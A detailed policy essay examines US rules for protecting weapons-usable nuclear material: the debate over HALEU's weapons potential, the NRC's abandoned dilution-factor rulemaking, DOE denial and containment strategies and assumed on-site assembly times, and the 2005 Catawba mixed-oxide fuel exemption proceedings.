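US power reactors now use uranium enriched to less than 5%. Many of the small reactors that companies want to build would need *high-assay low-enriched uranium*, or HALEU, which is enriched to between 5% and 20% (some writers start at 10%). When the NRC tightened security after September 2001, only research and test reactors were licensed to hold Category II amounts of material. If the new designs succeed, commercial companies will own far more HALEU, so it will matter more whether the 20% line is in the right place.

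In June 2024, Scott Kemp and four colleagues, including the physicist Richard Garwin and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, published "The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" in *Science*. According to Design Development Today's summary, they concluded from the open literature that HALEU enriched to well below 20% could be used to make a practical weapon, and that many proposed reactors could contain enough for one. A Union of Concerned Scientists release quotes a warning that countries with such fuel "would be only days away from a bomb".

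If Kemp and colleagues are right, the IAEA's categories would be in doubt as well as the American ones. The IAEA treats uranium enriched below 20% as material that a state would have to enrich further, with a conversion time of up to a year. Part of the HALEU range would instead belong with material that the IAEA expects a state to convert in weeks or less.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, rejected the paper, saying that turning the fuel into a weapon would be "highly complex and even impossible for certain fuel types". It also objected that the paper asked Congress for a review but prejudged the outcome by suggesting an enrichment limit for reactor fuel not far above 10%. The society said the recommendation contradicted a 2023 consensus report on nuclear fuel cycles by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

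The complaint about the review is fair, but it doesn't address the physics, where the two sides are partly talking about different things. If the task is "impossible for certain fuel types," nobody can do it with those fuels, but whether it is "highly complex" depends on who is attempting it. A task can be highly complex for a gang of thieves and routine for a country with a nuclear industry, and the warning about a bomb within days concerned countries. The society's reply is therefore somewhat reassuring about theft but less so about states.

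Kemp and colleagues wanted experts from the US weapons laboratories to carry out the review, which was sensible because those experts can use classified knowledge that outsiders can't. Jill Hruby gave the official response to the paper in a letter to *Science* on 2 January 2025 (Hruby 2025, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*). At the time, she headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), Hruby said that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, and named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors in the risk.

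The NRC's formula omits two of those factors, reactor type and fuel form, and considers enrichment only by whether it reaches 20%. So even the official reply to the paper implies that the categories are too crude for this fuel.

Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that the nuclear industry pushed back against the study. It is unclear whether the study went ahead. When the NRC proposed new rules for HALEU in June 2026, it justified them with security studies the government conducted after September 2001, not with a new assessment of the fuel.

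### What each reduction assumes

All the reductions tied to the material begin with something a technician can measure. They differ in how much they assume about the thief.

| Reduction | What a site can measure | What it assumes about thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium below 20% never reaches Category I | Enrichment | They cannot enrich it further |
| Radiation exemption at 1 gray per hour | Dose rate | They want to live |
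| Lower level for dilute or impure material | Percentage by weight | The processing would stop them or slow them down |
| Lower level for heavy items | Weight | They would need tools that the site keeps locked up |

The 20% enrichment line is the one based most firmly on the properties of the material. It also assumes that thieves couldn't enrich the uranium further, which is a safe assumption because enrichment takes an industrial plant. The line would be wrong only if uranium below 20% were usable in a weapon as it stands, and laboratory tests could settle that without any information about terrorists.

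The radiation exemption is the other extreme. At the present threshold, it rests almost entirely on a guess about adversaries' motives, although its dose rate makes it look like physics. Raising the threshold to 50 grays per hour would base the reduction in protection mostly on the material.

Dilution is an intermediate case. Part of the reduction in protection is well founded, because fuel with 7% plutonium will not become purer in storage and any thief would have to carry away more weight to get the same amount of plutonium. How much the extra processing would hinder a thief depends on the thief's skill, which cannot be determined by measuring the fuel.

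### The attempt to count dilution

NRC staff have been trying to bring dilution into the civil rules since 2009. After September 2001 the NRC had ordered individual sites to improve their security, and in 2006 its commissioners agreed to turn those orders into public regulations. In 2010 the commissioners widened that project by partly approving a staff request for new categories that would take account of attractiveness. They left out plants that reprocess spent fuel, which were to have a separate, lower-priority rulemaking. The NRC ended that rulemaking in 2021 because nobody seemed likely to apply for a licence.

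The staff's main tool was the *dilution factor*. Reed (2022), in *Enhanced Security for Special Nuclear Material*, a presentation by an NRC security specialist, defines it for solids as the share of an item's weight that is uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium, after leaving out any parts that are mechanically separable. There are three levels:

- non-dilute, at 20% or more for uranium-235 and 10% or more for uranium-233 and plutonium
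- moderately dilute, from 1% up to those limits
- highly dilute, below 1%

A can or a fuel rod's metal cladding would not count towards the total weight, because a thief could remove it. Mixed oxide fuel with 7% plutonium would have a factor of 0.07 and be moderately dilute. Under the staff's plan, a Category I amount of it would need roughly the protection of Category II. The site would still have armed guards, but with no minimum number, and would no longer need a dedicated tactical team. The site would aim to detect a theft at once and delay the thieves until the local police could recover the material.

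The factor depends on an assumption about the adversary as well as on the material's physical properties. Under the staff's definition, which Horowitz quotes, something is mechanically separable if a simple operation can remove it without specialized tools and without considerably increasing "the adversary's mission timeline". Someone therefore has to judge what would slow a thief down before doing the division, though for most materials the answer is probably obvious.

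It would also have created new thresholds at which protection changed abruptly. Fuel with 9.9% plutonium would have received lighter protection than fuel with 10.1%. Any system of categories has this problem, but these steps would have been smaller than the drop of two categories at 20% enrichment.

The NRC staff published a draft regulatory basis, the document that sets out the case for a rule, in June 2014. They received 26 sets of comments, and the NRC released the final version in April 2015 with a notice titled *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*. In *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, Harris and Rivers (2016), both of the NRC, wrote that the agency had last updated its regulations for protecting this material more than thirty years earlier. They said the planned replacement would give the same material equivalent protection at any kind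 of facility.

In April 2016 the commissioners suspended the work to consult other agencies. A working group with the Energy Department delivered its final report in August 2017, but it is classified, so outsiders can't tell what it concluded about dilution.

A year later the commissioners told the staff to restart quickly and limit the project to turning the post-2001 orders into regulations, which removed the new categories. The revised regulatory basis of March 2019 was therefore much smaller than the 2015 version, and it satisfied few people. Some of the orders were too sensitive to publish and would have had to stay in force alongside the new regulations. People at a public meeting in April complained that this would create a patchwork.

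The staff now wanted to stop the rulemaking. The NRC's 2019 draft notice, which has the same title as the 2015 one, gives two reasons. The sites had already made the improvements that the orders required, and a preliminary analysis found that the rulemaking would cost $770,000 more than it was worth. That conclusion is reasonable for the stripped-down version, since writing down what sites already do improves security very little. But the analysis covered only that version, so it doesn't show that taking dilution into account would have cost more than it was worth.

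In August 2021 the commissioners asked for a paper with a full range of options instead of simply accepting the recommendation. In October 2022 Reed told research reactor operators and others that the staff's options included making no changes, resuming the 2015 plan, and updating the rules for Category II only. The staff were also considering attractiveness again. Reed described the existing mixture of orders, letters and regulations as a patchwork. That same mixture had been a reason not to go ahead in 2019.

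The options paper was due on 2 October 2023. It led to no rule with a dilution factor, and Horowitz wrote in September 2025 that the NRC had never finalized the rulemaking. Horowitz nevertheless suggested using the staff's 2015 plan as a starting point for future reprocessing plants, where the plutonium might be dilute enough to justify lighter protection.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

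The current rulemaking stems instead from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and, for security, to cut unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The NRC published its proposed security rule on 26 June 2026 and estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, nearly all of it for industry.

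Under the proposal's theft provisions, Category I sites would hold fewer exercises, and each shift would have to take part in a full mock attack only once every three years. But the proposal would strengthen requirements for Category II sites, which would have to detect intruders promptly, check the backgrounds of people with access to the material, and delay a bulk theft long enough for a response force to intervene.

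The NRC says the second change is meant to close a gap. Its Category II rules date from 1979. After September 2001 it sent additional security orders to fuel plants in Categories I and III, but there were no Category II fuel plants, so it never developed extra measures for that category. The gap would now affect companies that plan to use HALEU.

Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, strongly opposes most of the package, which would also let reactor owners rely on local police instead of their own armed responders. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot" and takes it as recognition that the fuel is more dangerous than people had assumed. That interpretation goes further than the NRC's explanation, which refers to changes in the threat since 1979 and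 to helping new reactors get built. The proposal also leaves HALEU in Category II.

The NRC's explanation of its changes includes no dilution factor for any of the three categories of nuclear material. The NRC does say that Category II protection should be "commensurate to the attractiveness of the material", and the changes would allow the commissioners to add or remove requirements according to the risk at a particular site. An owner of dilute material could presumably use that to ask for fewer requirements. The NRC would then judge dilution case by case, without the published percentages that the staff proposed in 2015.

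Judging cases individually takes experienced people, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

The proposal would also delete the special security provisions for reactors that use mixed oxide fuel, which the NRC says it has never applied.

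Comments closed on 27 July 2026. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the president's order gave the agency eighteen months to finish its final rules, a period that ended on 23 November. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final security rule. Sites would then have 180 days to comply, so if the NRC keeps to that date, the 1979 Category II requirements will remain in use until the summer of 2027.

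## Can a guard force count on the time an intruder would need?

Guards can count on the time it takes to break through a barrier, because a site can measure it in tests. They have much less reason to count on the time an intruder would need to build a nuclear device inside the building. A 1997 Energy Department draft rule required guards to keep intruders away from the material altogether in places where an intruder could build one. The department's current order has no such rule and leaves the strategy to each site's security plan.

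### A race that starts with the alarm

The *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), a Sandia guide, divides security into detection, delay and response. The site has to complete all three before the intruder finishes.

A guard force can count only the time an intruder still needs after being detected, and an alarm isn't a detection until a person has checked it and judged it to be real. The guards' response time then includes passing on the message, collecting weapons and getting enough people to the right place.

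Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes to get from the fence to a vault, and an operator confirms the alarm after four. That leaves six minutes, so guards who need five arrive with a minute to spare. If the operator takes two minutes longer to check the camera, only four minutes remain and the guards are a minute late, even though the walls and locks are as strong as before.

Detection is therefore useful only up to a certain moment, which Whitehead and colleagues call the critical detection point. In the example it comes halfway, when five minutes of delay are left. If the intruder passes two independent sensors before then, with detection probabilities of 50% and 80%, the chance that at least one detects the intruder is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 90%. A near-perfect sensor on the vault door would not improve the guards' chance of stopping the intruder, because by then they could not arrive in time.

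Planners work this out for every route into the site and judge the site by the worst route. They assume the intruder will sneak as far as the critical point and then rush. The guards also have to win once they arrive. If they would win 80% of the time, the chance of stopping the attack falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Whitehead and colleagues admit there is no accepted standard method for calculating the guards' chance of winning, so that figure is less certain than the others.

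They give no credit at all for deterrence, because it is so hard to measure.

### An hour that nobody can test

Now suppose the guards need forty minutes. With six minutes of delay remaining, they arrive thirty-four minutes too late, and the site plainly fails.

But the site's planner might argue that the intruders would want to build a device on the spot, and that this would take them an hour. The remaining delay becomes 6 + 60 = 66 minutes, and a forty-minute response now has twenty-six minutes to spare. The site passes, though nobody has hired a guard or strengthened a door. (All these times are invented.)

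The plan now depends on the intruders needing that full hour. If they need only half an hour, the guards are late again. The site can't test the figure the way it could test a door, because the time needed depends on the intruders' skill and preparation. The guards would also have to fight their way into a building that the intruders had already held for thirty-four minutes. And the hour is irrelevant if the intruders want to do something else with the material, such as steal or disperse it.

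The assumption that an intruder needs no assembly time could also be wrong. The site would then have paid for more guards than it needed, but that is a much less serious mistake than relying on assembly time the intruder doesn't need.

### Denial, containment, recapture and pursuit

The Department of Energy's strategies differ in where guards have to stop intruders. The department states this most clearly in its *Manual for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft it circulated for comment.

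*Denial* means keeping intruders from reaching the material. *Containment* means keeping them from leaving with it. If those fail, guards try to retake the material or the building (*recapture* or *recovery*) or chase the thieves (*pursuit*).

The draft required denial wherever access would create an unacceptable risk of any of these:

- theft of Category I material
- a nuclear dispersal or detonation, or a credible threat of one
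- the use of material at the site for "onsite assembly of an improvised nuclear device"

It required containment for smaller amounts that a thief could add up to a Category I quantity, which the department calls *roll-up*.

The choice of strategy changes how much time the guards have. Suppose the intruders need six more minutes to reach the vault and another twelve to get back over the fence. A fifteen-minute response is fast enough for containment, which gives the guards all eighteen minutes, but nine minutes too late for denial, which gives them only six. Intruders who plan to build a device on the spot don't need to leave, so the guards can't count on the twelve minutes of escape time.

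A denial strategy fails as soon as intruders reach the material, so it in effect sets the assembly time to zero. If assembly takes longer, the delay helps guards who try to retake the building, but the site can't use it to justify a slower response.

Keeping guards close by at all hours is expensive, and a site manager could fairly object that it is wasteful if intruders would really need most of a day. The department does consider difficulty once, when it decides which sites hold material that intruders could use on the spot, so a site without that label gets some credit for difficulty. Specialists can at least make that judgement in advance and base much of it on the material.

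### The exercise at Los Alamos

In October 2000, the Energy Department's oversight office staged a mock attack on Technical Area 18, a Los Alamos laboratory site that held research reactors and tons of weapons-grade material. According to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, published in 2001 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the attackers reached reactor fuel and had enough time to build an improvised nuclear device.

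Nobody built anything in the exercise, so saying there was "enough time" means comparing what happened with a classified estimate of how long the work would take. Elsewhere POGO argues more simply that the guards failed to keep the attackers out and that a detonation was therefore possible. The exercise would be scored the same way under a denial strategy, which doesn't require an assembly time. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from the exercise about how long assembly takes.

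POGO is also the main source for the department's reaction. On 22 November 2000 John Gordon, who headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote an angry letter to the laboratory's director. He listed "several significant weaknesses" in the site's strategy, its training and the guards' grasp of their procedures, and threatened to suspend all activities there. He also thought the site could fix the problems without significant extra cost. The passage POGO quotes confirms that the exercise went badly, but it does not mention an improvised device.

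A headquarters team visited in December and found that the laboratory had made improvements but had not tested whether they worked. In April, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had already ordered all weapons-usable material removed from the site by 2004.

POGO was well informed but not neutral. Its paid consultant, Peter Stockton, had been Richardson's special assistant and had written some of the memos it quotes. Many of its other sources were anonymous. It reports that guards at the department's sites lost more than half of their exercises, but the true figure is classified. The department had complained that an earlier mock attack on the same site was unfair. POGO thought the exercises favoured the guards, who knew to within an hour or two when the attack would come.

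Secrecy also limited who could work on the problem. By POGO's account, officials could discuss the possibility of on-site assembly openly, but the department kept the details in a special access programme open to only a small group. Keeping those details secret is sensible, but it means a security planner outside the group cannot check an assumed assembly time, which is another reason not to rely on one.

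### Is the denial rule still in force?

Practice seems to have lagged behind the 1997 draft. Brian told Congress in *Testimony of Danielle Brian, POGO's Executive Director, on Inadequate Security* that most sites at risk of on-site assembly had aimed to contain intruders until the department changed its strategy. NNSA said that adopting denial, with recapture and recovery as a back-up, was one of the steps it took after the attacks of September 2001.

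In April 2004 the Deputy Secretary of Energy issued guidance on which sites were vulnerable to on-site assembly. Two months earlier, five sites in another branch of the department that held large amounts of Category I material had approved new security plans. GAO warned that some of them might have to change strategy because of the guidance. It also urged the department to re-examine how it graded the threat at such sites. The department promised to consider this, and the Secretary later ordered a review of the design basis threat.

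The link between denial and on-site assembly is harder to find in later orders. The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) told sites with the most sensitive material to plan for "denial or containment", together with recapture, recovery or pursuit by armed guards. Its general requirements for that material did not use on-site assembly to choose between denial and containment.

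On 5 August 2026 the Department of Energy cancelled that order and its order on guard forces. The replacement, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), mentions neither denial nor on-site assembly. Contractors write a protection strategy for each site, and a federal official approves it. A year earlier, the department's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025) had already given local managers much of the authority to decide.

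The rule may still apply elsewhere. NNSA sites must still start from the department's design basis threat, which is classified, and individual site plans may also require denial. Contractors remain bound by the cancelled orders until their contracts change. PHMSA's *10 CFR 73.37 vs. DOE CRDs* (2026), a comparison table from the US regulator of hazardous materials transport, still used the cancelled guard-force order later that August and listed denial among the guards' aims.

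The rules are weaker outside NNSA. Sites there now write their own description of the adversary's numbers, capabilities, equipment and tactics, based on threat findings that a federal official has approved. The Department of Energy reasonably wants to replace "one-size-fits-all methods" and spend its money where the risk is greatest, but the order does not prohibit sites from assuming an adversary who would need an hour. The approving official would have to notice that assumption and reject it.

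### What a site may count on

Every security plan also relies on assumptions about the site, such as that guards are at their posts and that someone will notice an alarm. These are safer than an assumption about assembly time because the site controls whether they hold and an inspector can check them. No regulator seems to have published a single doctrine on when such assumptions may count as protection, so a reader has to piece the conditions together from separate orders and from practice.

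Whitehead and colleagues say that guards in fixed, well-protected positions can count as delay, but they give guards little credit for detection because a guard at a post or on patrol is typically unlikely to spot an intruder. Under the 2026 order, contractors must ensure that guards are fit and trained enough to meet the site's response times, and must test or assess the essential parts of the job.

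The 2021 order required sites to maintain their security systems and test how well they performed, but a working sensor helps only if somebody acts on the alarm. POGO reports that in 1999 an employee at the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado set off an alarm by leaving through a security door, and the guards never found out who it was.

A site earns credit for a procedure by making an enforceable commitment to follow it. Under the 2026 order, an approved security plan has the same force as a department order, and a contractor that breaks it can face a civil penalty. At a civil reactor such as Catawba, a licence condition serves a similar purpose. Informal promises have been less reliable. When experts visited Rocky Flats in October 1999, they found the same problems that the plant had agreed to fix two years earlier.

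Richardson's security team found in July 1999 that Rocky Flats was keeping plutonium outside its vault without the extra guards that the rules required. The managers denied it, then admitted that it happened eight hours a day, five days a week, or about 24% of the time. Cutting the estimated risk by three-quarters on that basis would be valid only if intruders arrived at random. Anyone who knew the schedule would come while the plutonium was outside the vault, which is when the extra guards are needed to protect it.

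Mock attacks test several of these assumptions together and can expose errors that a paper analysis misses. Dozens of computer simulations predicted that the guards would win a 1997 exercise at Technical Area 18, but the guards lost, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that POGO cites.

But an exercise is useful only if the guards don't know the attack plan in advance. POGO reports that during a demonstration for senior officials in early 1999, which the guards won, one of the attackers noticed that a guard was carrying an outline of the plan.

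Sites' self-assessments have a similar weakness. The department's Inspector General interviewed 28 Los Alamos security staff who had carried out self-assessments, and 8 believed they had been pressured to change or soften the results. That finding is old, but it is relevant again because contractors are expected to assess and report their own performance regularly under the 2026 order. The Department of Energy (2016) had given performance testing its own annex, with sections on test frequency and exercise rules. The new order leaves most of this to the site plans.

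The rules on roll-up come closest to a written test for giving credit, and they have become more lenient. An order from the Department of Energy (2002) required a site that held several smaller amounts of nuclear material in one security area to protect them as one large amount if a thief could combine them. A site was exempt only if it showed that the risk would not rise even if its protective measures failed, so the measures earned no credit.

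By 2021 the Department of Energy let a site rely on measures that made roll-up implausible. A site that removed those measures had to return to the higher level of protection until a new analysis justified the lower one.

Under the 2026 order, roll-up depends on whether the adversary defined for a site could bring the material together and "complete adversarial tasks". The order does not list those tasks. If they include building a device, a site could argue that it needs less protection because its adversary would lack the time or skill.

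## Did US regulators accept less protection because the fuel would be hard to turn into a weapon?

In 2005 the NRC excused the Catawba nuclear power station from several Category I security rules while it held four unused assemblies of plutonium fuel, partly because the fuel would be hard to turn into a weapon. The NRC's staff said that anyone who wanted a weapon would first need an elaborate process to extract the plutonium. They also relied on the size and weight of the fuel, and on extra security that the owner, Duke Energy, had promised.

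The NRC's staff reviewed Duke's application, and a licensing board of three administrative judges within the agency heard the objections to it. The Commission, the five members who head the agency, overruled the board.

### Four assemblies for a test

The Catawba nuclear plant in South Carolina normally runs on low-enriched uranium. In February 2003 Duke asked to test four assemblies of mixed oxide fuel there. The test was part of a joint programme in which the United States and Russia were to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium by turning it into reactor fuel. A French factory would make the assemblies, and the Energy Department would deliver them by truck.

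The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a campaign group that had opposed plutonium fuel since 1999, challenged the application. Its *Anti-Plutonium Campaign Wins Concessions* put the plutonium in the four assemblies at 80 kilograms, which is forty times the Category I threshold.

The strict Category I rules would apply to Catawba only briefly, from when Duke signed for the fuel assemblies until they were in the reactor core. After that, their radioactivity would exempt them from most of the theft rules.

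Duke agreed that it needed more security than it did for uranium fuel. But it didn't think it needed all the measures the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required at the country's two Category I fuel plants, so it asked for exemptions in four areas. The judges described the rules and Duke's alternatives in the NRC's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005).

| Area | Category I rule | What Duke offered |
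|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Workers with access need NRC clearances | Its own background checks and monitoring, plus Energy Department clearances for everyone handling the fuel |
| Searches | Two armed guards at each entrance to the storage area, and searches there | Searches at the outer boundary and controlled access further in |
| Barriers | Three barriers around the material, and a double one at the perimeter | Existing barriers, with storage and control measures in place of a third |
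| Armed response | A tactical response team of at least five, with regular mock attacks and a fitness test every three months | Its existing armed officers, with fewer exercises and a yearly fitness test |

As the party that wanted less protection, Duke had the burden of showing that the exemptions would not "endanger life or property or the common defense and security" and were in the public interest. It also had to show that its security as a whole would give "high assurance" of protection.

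### What nobody disputed

The parties agreed about the fuel itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of 8 December lists four facts that were not in real dispute:

- the plutonium was less concentrated than in other Category I material
- it made up less than 6% of the fuel by weight, in particles spread through a uranium ceramic
- each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms)
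- a weapon would take a large quantity of fuel and "an elaborate extraction process"

A technician could check the first three, but "elaborate" leaves open who could do the work.

The assemblies are large, and their weight makes them hard to carry away. But by the League's figure, each would hold about 20 kilograms of plutonium, ten times the Category I threshold.

### Does attractiveness depend on the thief?

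Duke called the assemblies "a relatively unattractive target for theft", and the NRC staff agreed. No NRC regulation specifically covered mixed oxide assemblies at the time, so the staff used the Energy Department's attractiveness levels, under which the fuel was not Category I. Two department representatives confirmed the grading to the staff.

Sherri Cross, a staff witness who had worked with the Energy Department's system, explained that the department assumes an adversary would target the material closest to being a weapon.

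The staff held that an adversary's skills and resources play no part in the grading. Edwin Lyman, who testified for the League, said that a material's attractiveness depends partly on them. One of the staff's own witnesses gave him some support by testifying that terrorists' ability to turn nuclear fuel into a weapon would depend on their experience.

Both sides were partly right. Plutonium metal is closer to a weapon than mixed oxide fuel is, so the staff could rank the two materials without knowing anything about the thief. But the ranking alone wasn't enough to decide how much protection to remove. Having to extract the plutonium from the fuel would stop a group that lacked the skill, but would only delay a skilled group after the theft. Against a skilled group, the fuel needs nearly as much guarding as the metal. The staff therefore had to consider the thief's skill when deciding how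 many guards each grade of material required.

The idea that thieves go for the best target holds only as long as that target is no harder to reach than the others. If a regulator lightens the protection of the less attractive material, a thief might reasonably prefer it.

The League also offered evidence that the Energy Department and international authorities put unused mixed oxide fuel in a more sensitive safeguards category. That fits the IAEA's conversion times, but those times apply to a well-prepared state and don't establish what a group of thieves could do.

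Duke also made an argument that didn't depend on bomb-making. It already had to defend Catawba against saboteurs, and it thought theft was harder than sabotage because thieves must find the fuel and escape with it. The League replied that the NRC had meant its design basis threat for theft to be more severe than the one for sabotage. In 1977 the Commission had explained that sabotage at a reactor would generally do less harm than a nuclear explosion. The League was thus answering an argument about the chance that a theft would succeed with one about the severity of the consequences.

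### Nobody would define the adversary

The parties spent much of 2004 arguing over how strong an attacker Duke should have to defeat. After September 2001 the NRC had ordered the two Category I fuel plants to prepare for a stronger adversary than the one in its published rules, and the League wanted the same for Catawba.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused in July, in its *Memorandum and Order* (2004), known as CLI-04-19. It held that the orders bound only the two plants that had received them. It also called the security needs at Catawba "visibly different" and quoted a May staff evaluation that had already described the fuel as unattractive to adversaries.

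In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Security-Related Contentions)* (2004), the board agreed to hear one of the League's five security objections, the claim that Duke's exemptions failed the legal test.

In October the Commission refused to give the League two classified documents and said there was "no rational reason" for Catawba to have a significantly different level of security from the one it already had. The League complained that this decided the case before anyone had heard the evidence. In its December order the Commission denied prejudging the case. It said that Catawba did need more protection than an ordinary reactor, and that the board would decide whether Duke's extra measures were enough. The League still had reason to worry, because a board is unlikely to ignore such a remark from the body that reviews its rulings.

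Duke was unhappy for a different reason. On 6 December its law firm, Winston & Strawn (2004), urged the Commission to specify the number of attackers, their weapons and the help they might get from insiders. Duke had argued that it was "untenable" for a private company to decide these details, and the board couldn't decide them either because it had no access to classified threat information.

Two days later the Commission declined, preferring to wait for the board to develop a full record. It called the case "sui generis", or one of a kind, and said it would not be easy to turn into general guidance.

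So the board held its four-day hearing in January 2005 without the government's secret assessment of the adversary. The hearing was closed to the public. According to the League, only Lyman and its lawyer, Diane Curran, could see the sensitive information on its behalf.

### What the judges decided

The staff granted the exemptions on 3 March 2005, a week before the board ruled, and gave their reasons in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Duke Energy Corporation, North Carolina Electric Membership Corporation, Saluda River Electric Cooperative* (2005). For the worker clearances, they cited the fuel's low plutonium content, its composition, its size and weight, and Duke's extra measures. For the guards, barriers and searches, they added that a weapon would take a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate extraction. This is the clearest case in the proceeding of credit for difficulty. The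 notice doesn't estimate how long the extraction would take or who could manage it, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction in protection the difficulty of extraction was meant to justify.

On 10 March the board approved the same exemptions, but mostly for other reasons. It gave little weight to the Energy Department's grading and instead considered whether Duke's substitute for each rule was good enough. For example, some of Duke's background checks were less detailed than the NRC's, but Duke reviewed its workers more often. The board also thought that Duke had enough armed officers and trained them well enough, even though they were not designated a tactical response team.

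The judges accepted that the argument about attractiveness had merit "to a point". But they were not convinced that terrorists would find the fuel wholly unattractive, or that terrorist organizations would lack the "resources, experience or expertise" to use it in some kind of nuclear weapon. They wrote that attractiveness depends in practice on the experience and abilities of the people concerned, which was essentially Lyman's position.

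The board did not find that any group could build a weapon from this fuel. It found that Duke and the staff had not shown that none could, so it treated the capability as unknown and declined to give credit for its absence. It still granted the exemptions, subject to four conditions. The NRC blacked out parts of them in the public version, but the outline is clear:

- Duke had to change a security procedure so that it covered everybody, including the guards.
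- Before the fuel arrived, Duke had to show in exercises, including mock attacks, that it could stop a theft.
- Until the fuel was in the core, Duke had to watch part of the site continuously.
- Duke had to finish its written procedures for matters such as the handover from the Energy Department, cooperation with local police and assigning armed officers to the fuel.

The demand for exercises is most closely connected to the argument about skill. If competent terrorists might want the fuel, it matters whether the guards can stop a theft. The judges were troubled by gaps in what Duke had practised, and the NRC had apparently not observed a mock attack at Catawba since 1997.

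The other conditions had more ordinary origins. The change of procedure came from a concern about violent insiders, and Duke was still completing some of its written procedures at the time of the hearing. All four conditions covered things that Duke controlled and an inspector could check, unlike a terrorist's expertise.

The League welcomed the conditions but later overstated one of its successes. After the hearing, it had asked the judges to consider a speech by Spencer Abraham, then the departing Energy Secretary. He had ordered a review of how to create an elite guard force for sites with Category I or Category II material. The League took this as a sign that the Energy Department might stop treating the two categories differently. In its account of the ruling, the League says the judges rejected the argument about the fuel's attractiveness partly because of the speech. The judges added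 the speech to the record but said it had no great significance for their findings, because they hadn't relied much on the department's categories.

### The Commission removes the conditions

None of the parties appealed. On 21 April, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the case on its own initiative in its *Memorandum and Order* (2005), known as CLI-05-10, and asked whether the conditions had been necessary.

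By then the question made little practical difference, because Duke had already complied. The League argued that the matter was moot, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled anyway so that nobody would think it approved of the conditions. On 20 June it disapproved all four in its *Memorandum and Order* (2005), known as CLI-05-14.

The Commission gave two main reasons. It thought the board had made "generalized assumptions" about how attractive the fuel was, against the weight of the evidence. It also thought the board had focused on the wrong issue. The Commission's regulations assumed that somebody would want to steal such material, so the issue was whether Duke's security was good enough given that risk. The Commission thought Duke and the staff had shown that it was, for example by demonstrating that the guards could defeat either of two attacks the League had described.

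The criticism of the board's evidence is the weaker of the two. The Commission wrote as if the board had found the fuel relatively attractive, when the board had only declined to rule out that it would attract anyone. The Commission also did not discuss the board's doubts about terrorists' expertise. Outsiders can't weigh the evidence the Commission cited because it is in a closed transcript. But the page numbers are public, and they include the pages the board had cited for the staff witness's testimony that capability depends on experience.

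The argument about the rules is better, but it also weakens the staff's case. If the NRC assumes that someone will want to steal the fuel, then calling the fuel unattractive does little to justify the exemptions, and the staff had relied heavily on that description. The Commission could answer that the staff also considered how hard the assemblies would be to remove, which does affect whether the guards could stop a theft. That is fair, but it supports giving credit for the assemblies' weight and size, not for the difficulty of making a weapon.

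The two attacks are also weaker evidence than they seem. The League had described them mainly because Duke asked for examples, and had never offered them as a complete test. Duke and the staff responded with testimony that the attacks would probably fail. The board's condition had required a more demanding test, a mock attack that the guards could lose. Duke must have carried out such exercises by June, since it had met the conditions, but the Commission did not mention the results.

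The Commission also sharply criticized the board over how it read the published threat of theft, which describes a small group that can operate as "two or more teams". Duke and the staff took this to mean that a site only had to be able to defeat two teams. The board thought a site had to be ready for more than two as well, because the attackers choose how to divide themselves. The Commission called for an end to "needless speculation and misinterpretation" and told future boards to refer such questions to it. But in December Duke had asked the Commission to define the adversary, and the Commission had left the matter to the board.

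### How far does the precedent reach?

The Commission's decision is too narrow to support a general rule that a site needs less protection if thieves would struggle to build a weapon. The Commission made no finding about what any group could do, and it set no standard for how difficult building a weapon must be before an owner can claim credit for that difficulty.

It also did not change the theft threat that Duke had to plan for. Until the fuel was in the core, Duke still had to be able to defeat the adversary described in the published rules, a small group of well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, vehicles and possibly help from an insider. The exemptions changed how Duke had to defend against this group but did not let Duke assume a weaker one. However, post-2001 orders required the fuel plants to prepare for a stronger adversary, so Catawba did not have to meet the highest standard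 then in force for Category I material.

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff approved the test, Tad Marsh, a commission official, said that Duke's added security measures went beyond those for conventional uranium fuel. Protection at Catawba therefore increased when the plutonium arrived, though by less than the Category I rules would normally require.

The Commission called the case one of a kind, which also limits how far it applies to other cases, though less than it might seem to. It used the phrase in December 2004, when it was declining to give guidance, and did not repeat it when it struck out the conditions. In June it pointed out that it sometimes decides moot cases to clarify important issues for the future. But its only explicit instruction for future cases was about who should interpret the design basis threat. The owner of some other dilute material could cite the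 order to show that the Commission had found this fuel unattractive, but would still have to show that its own guards could stop a theft.

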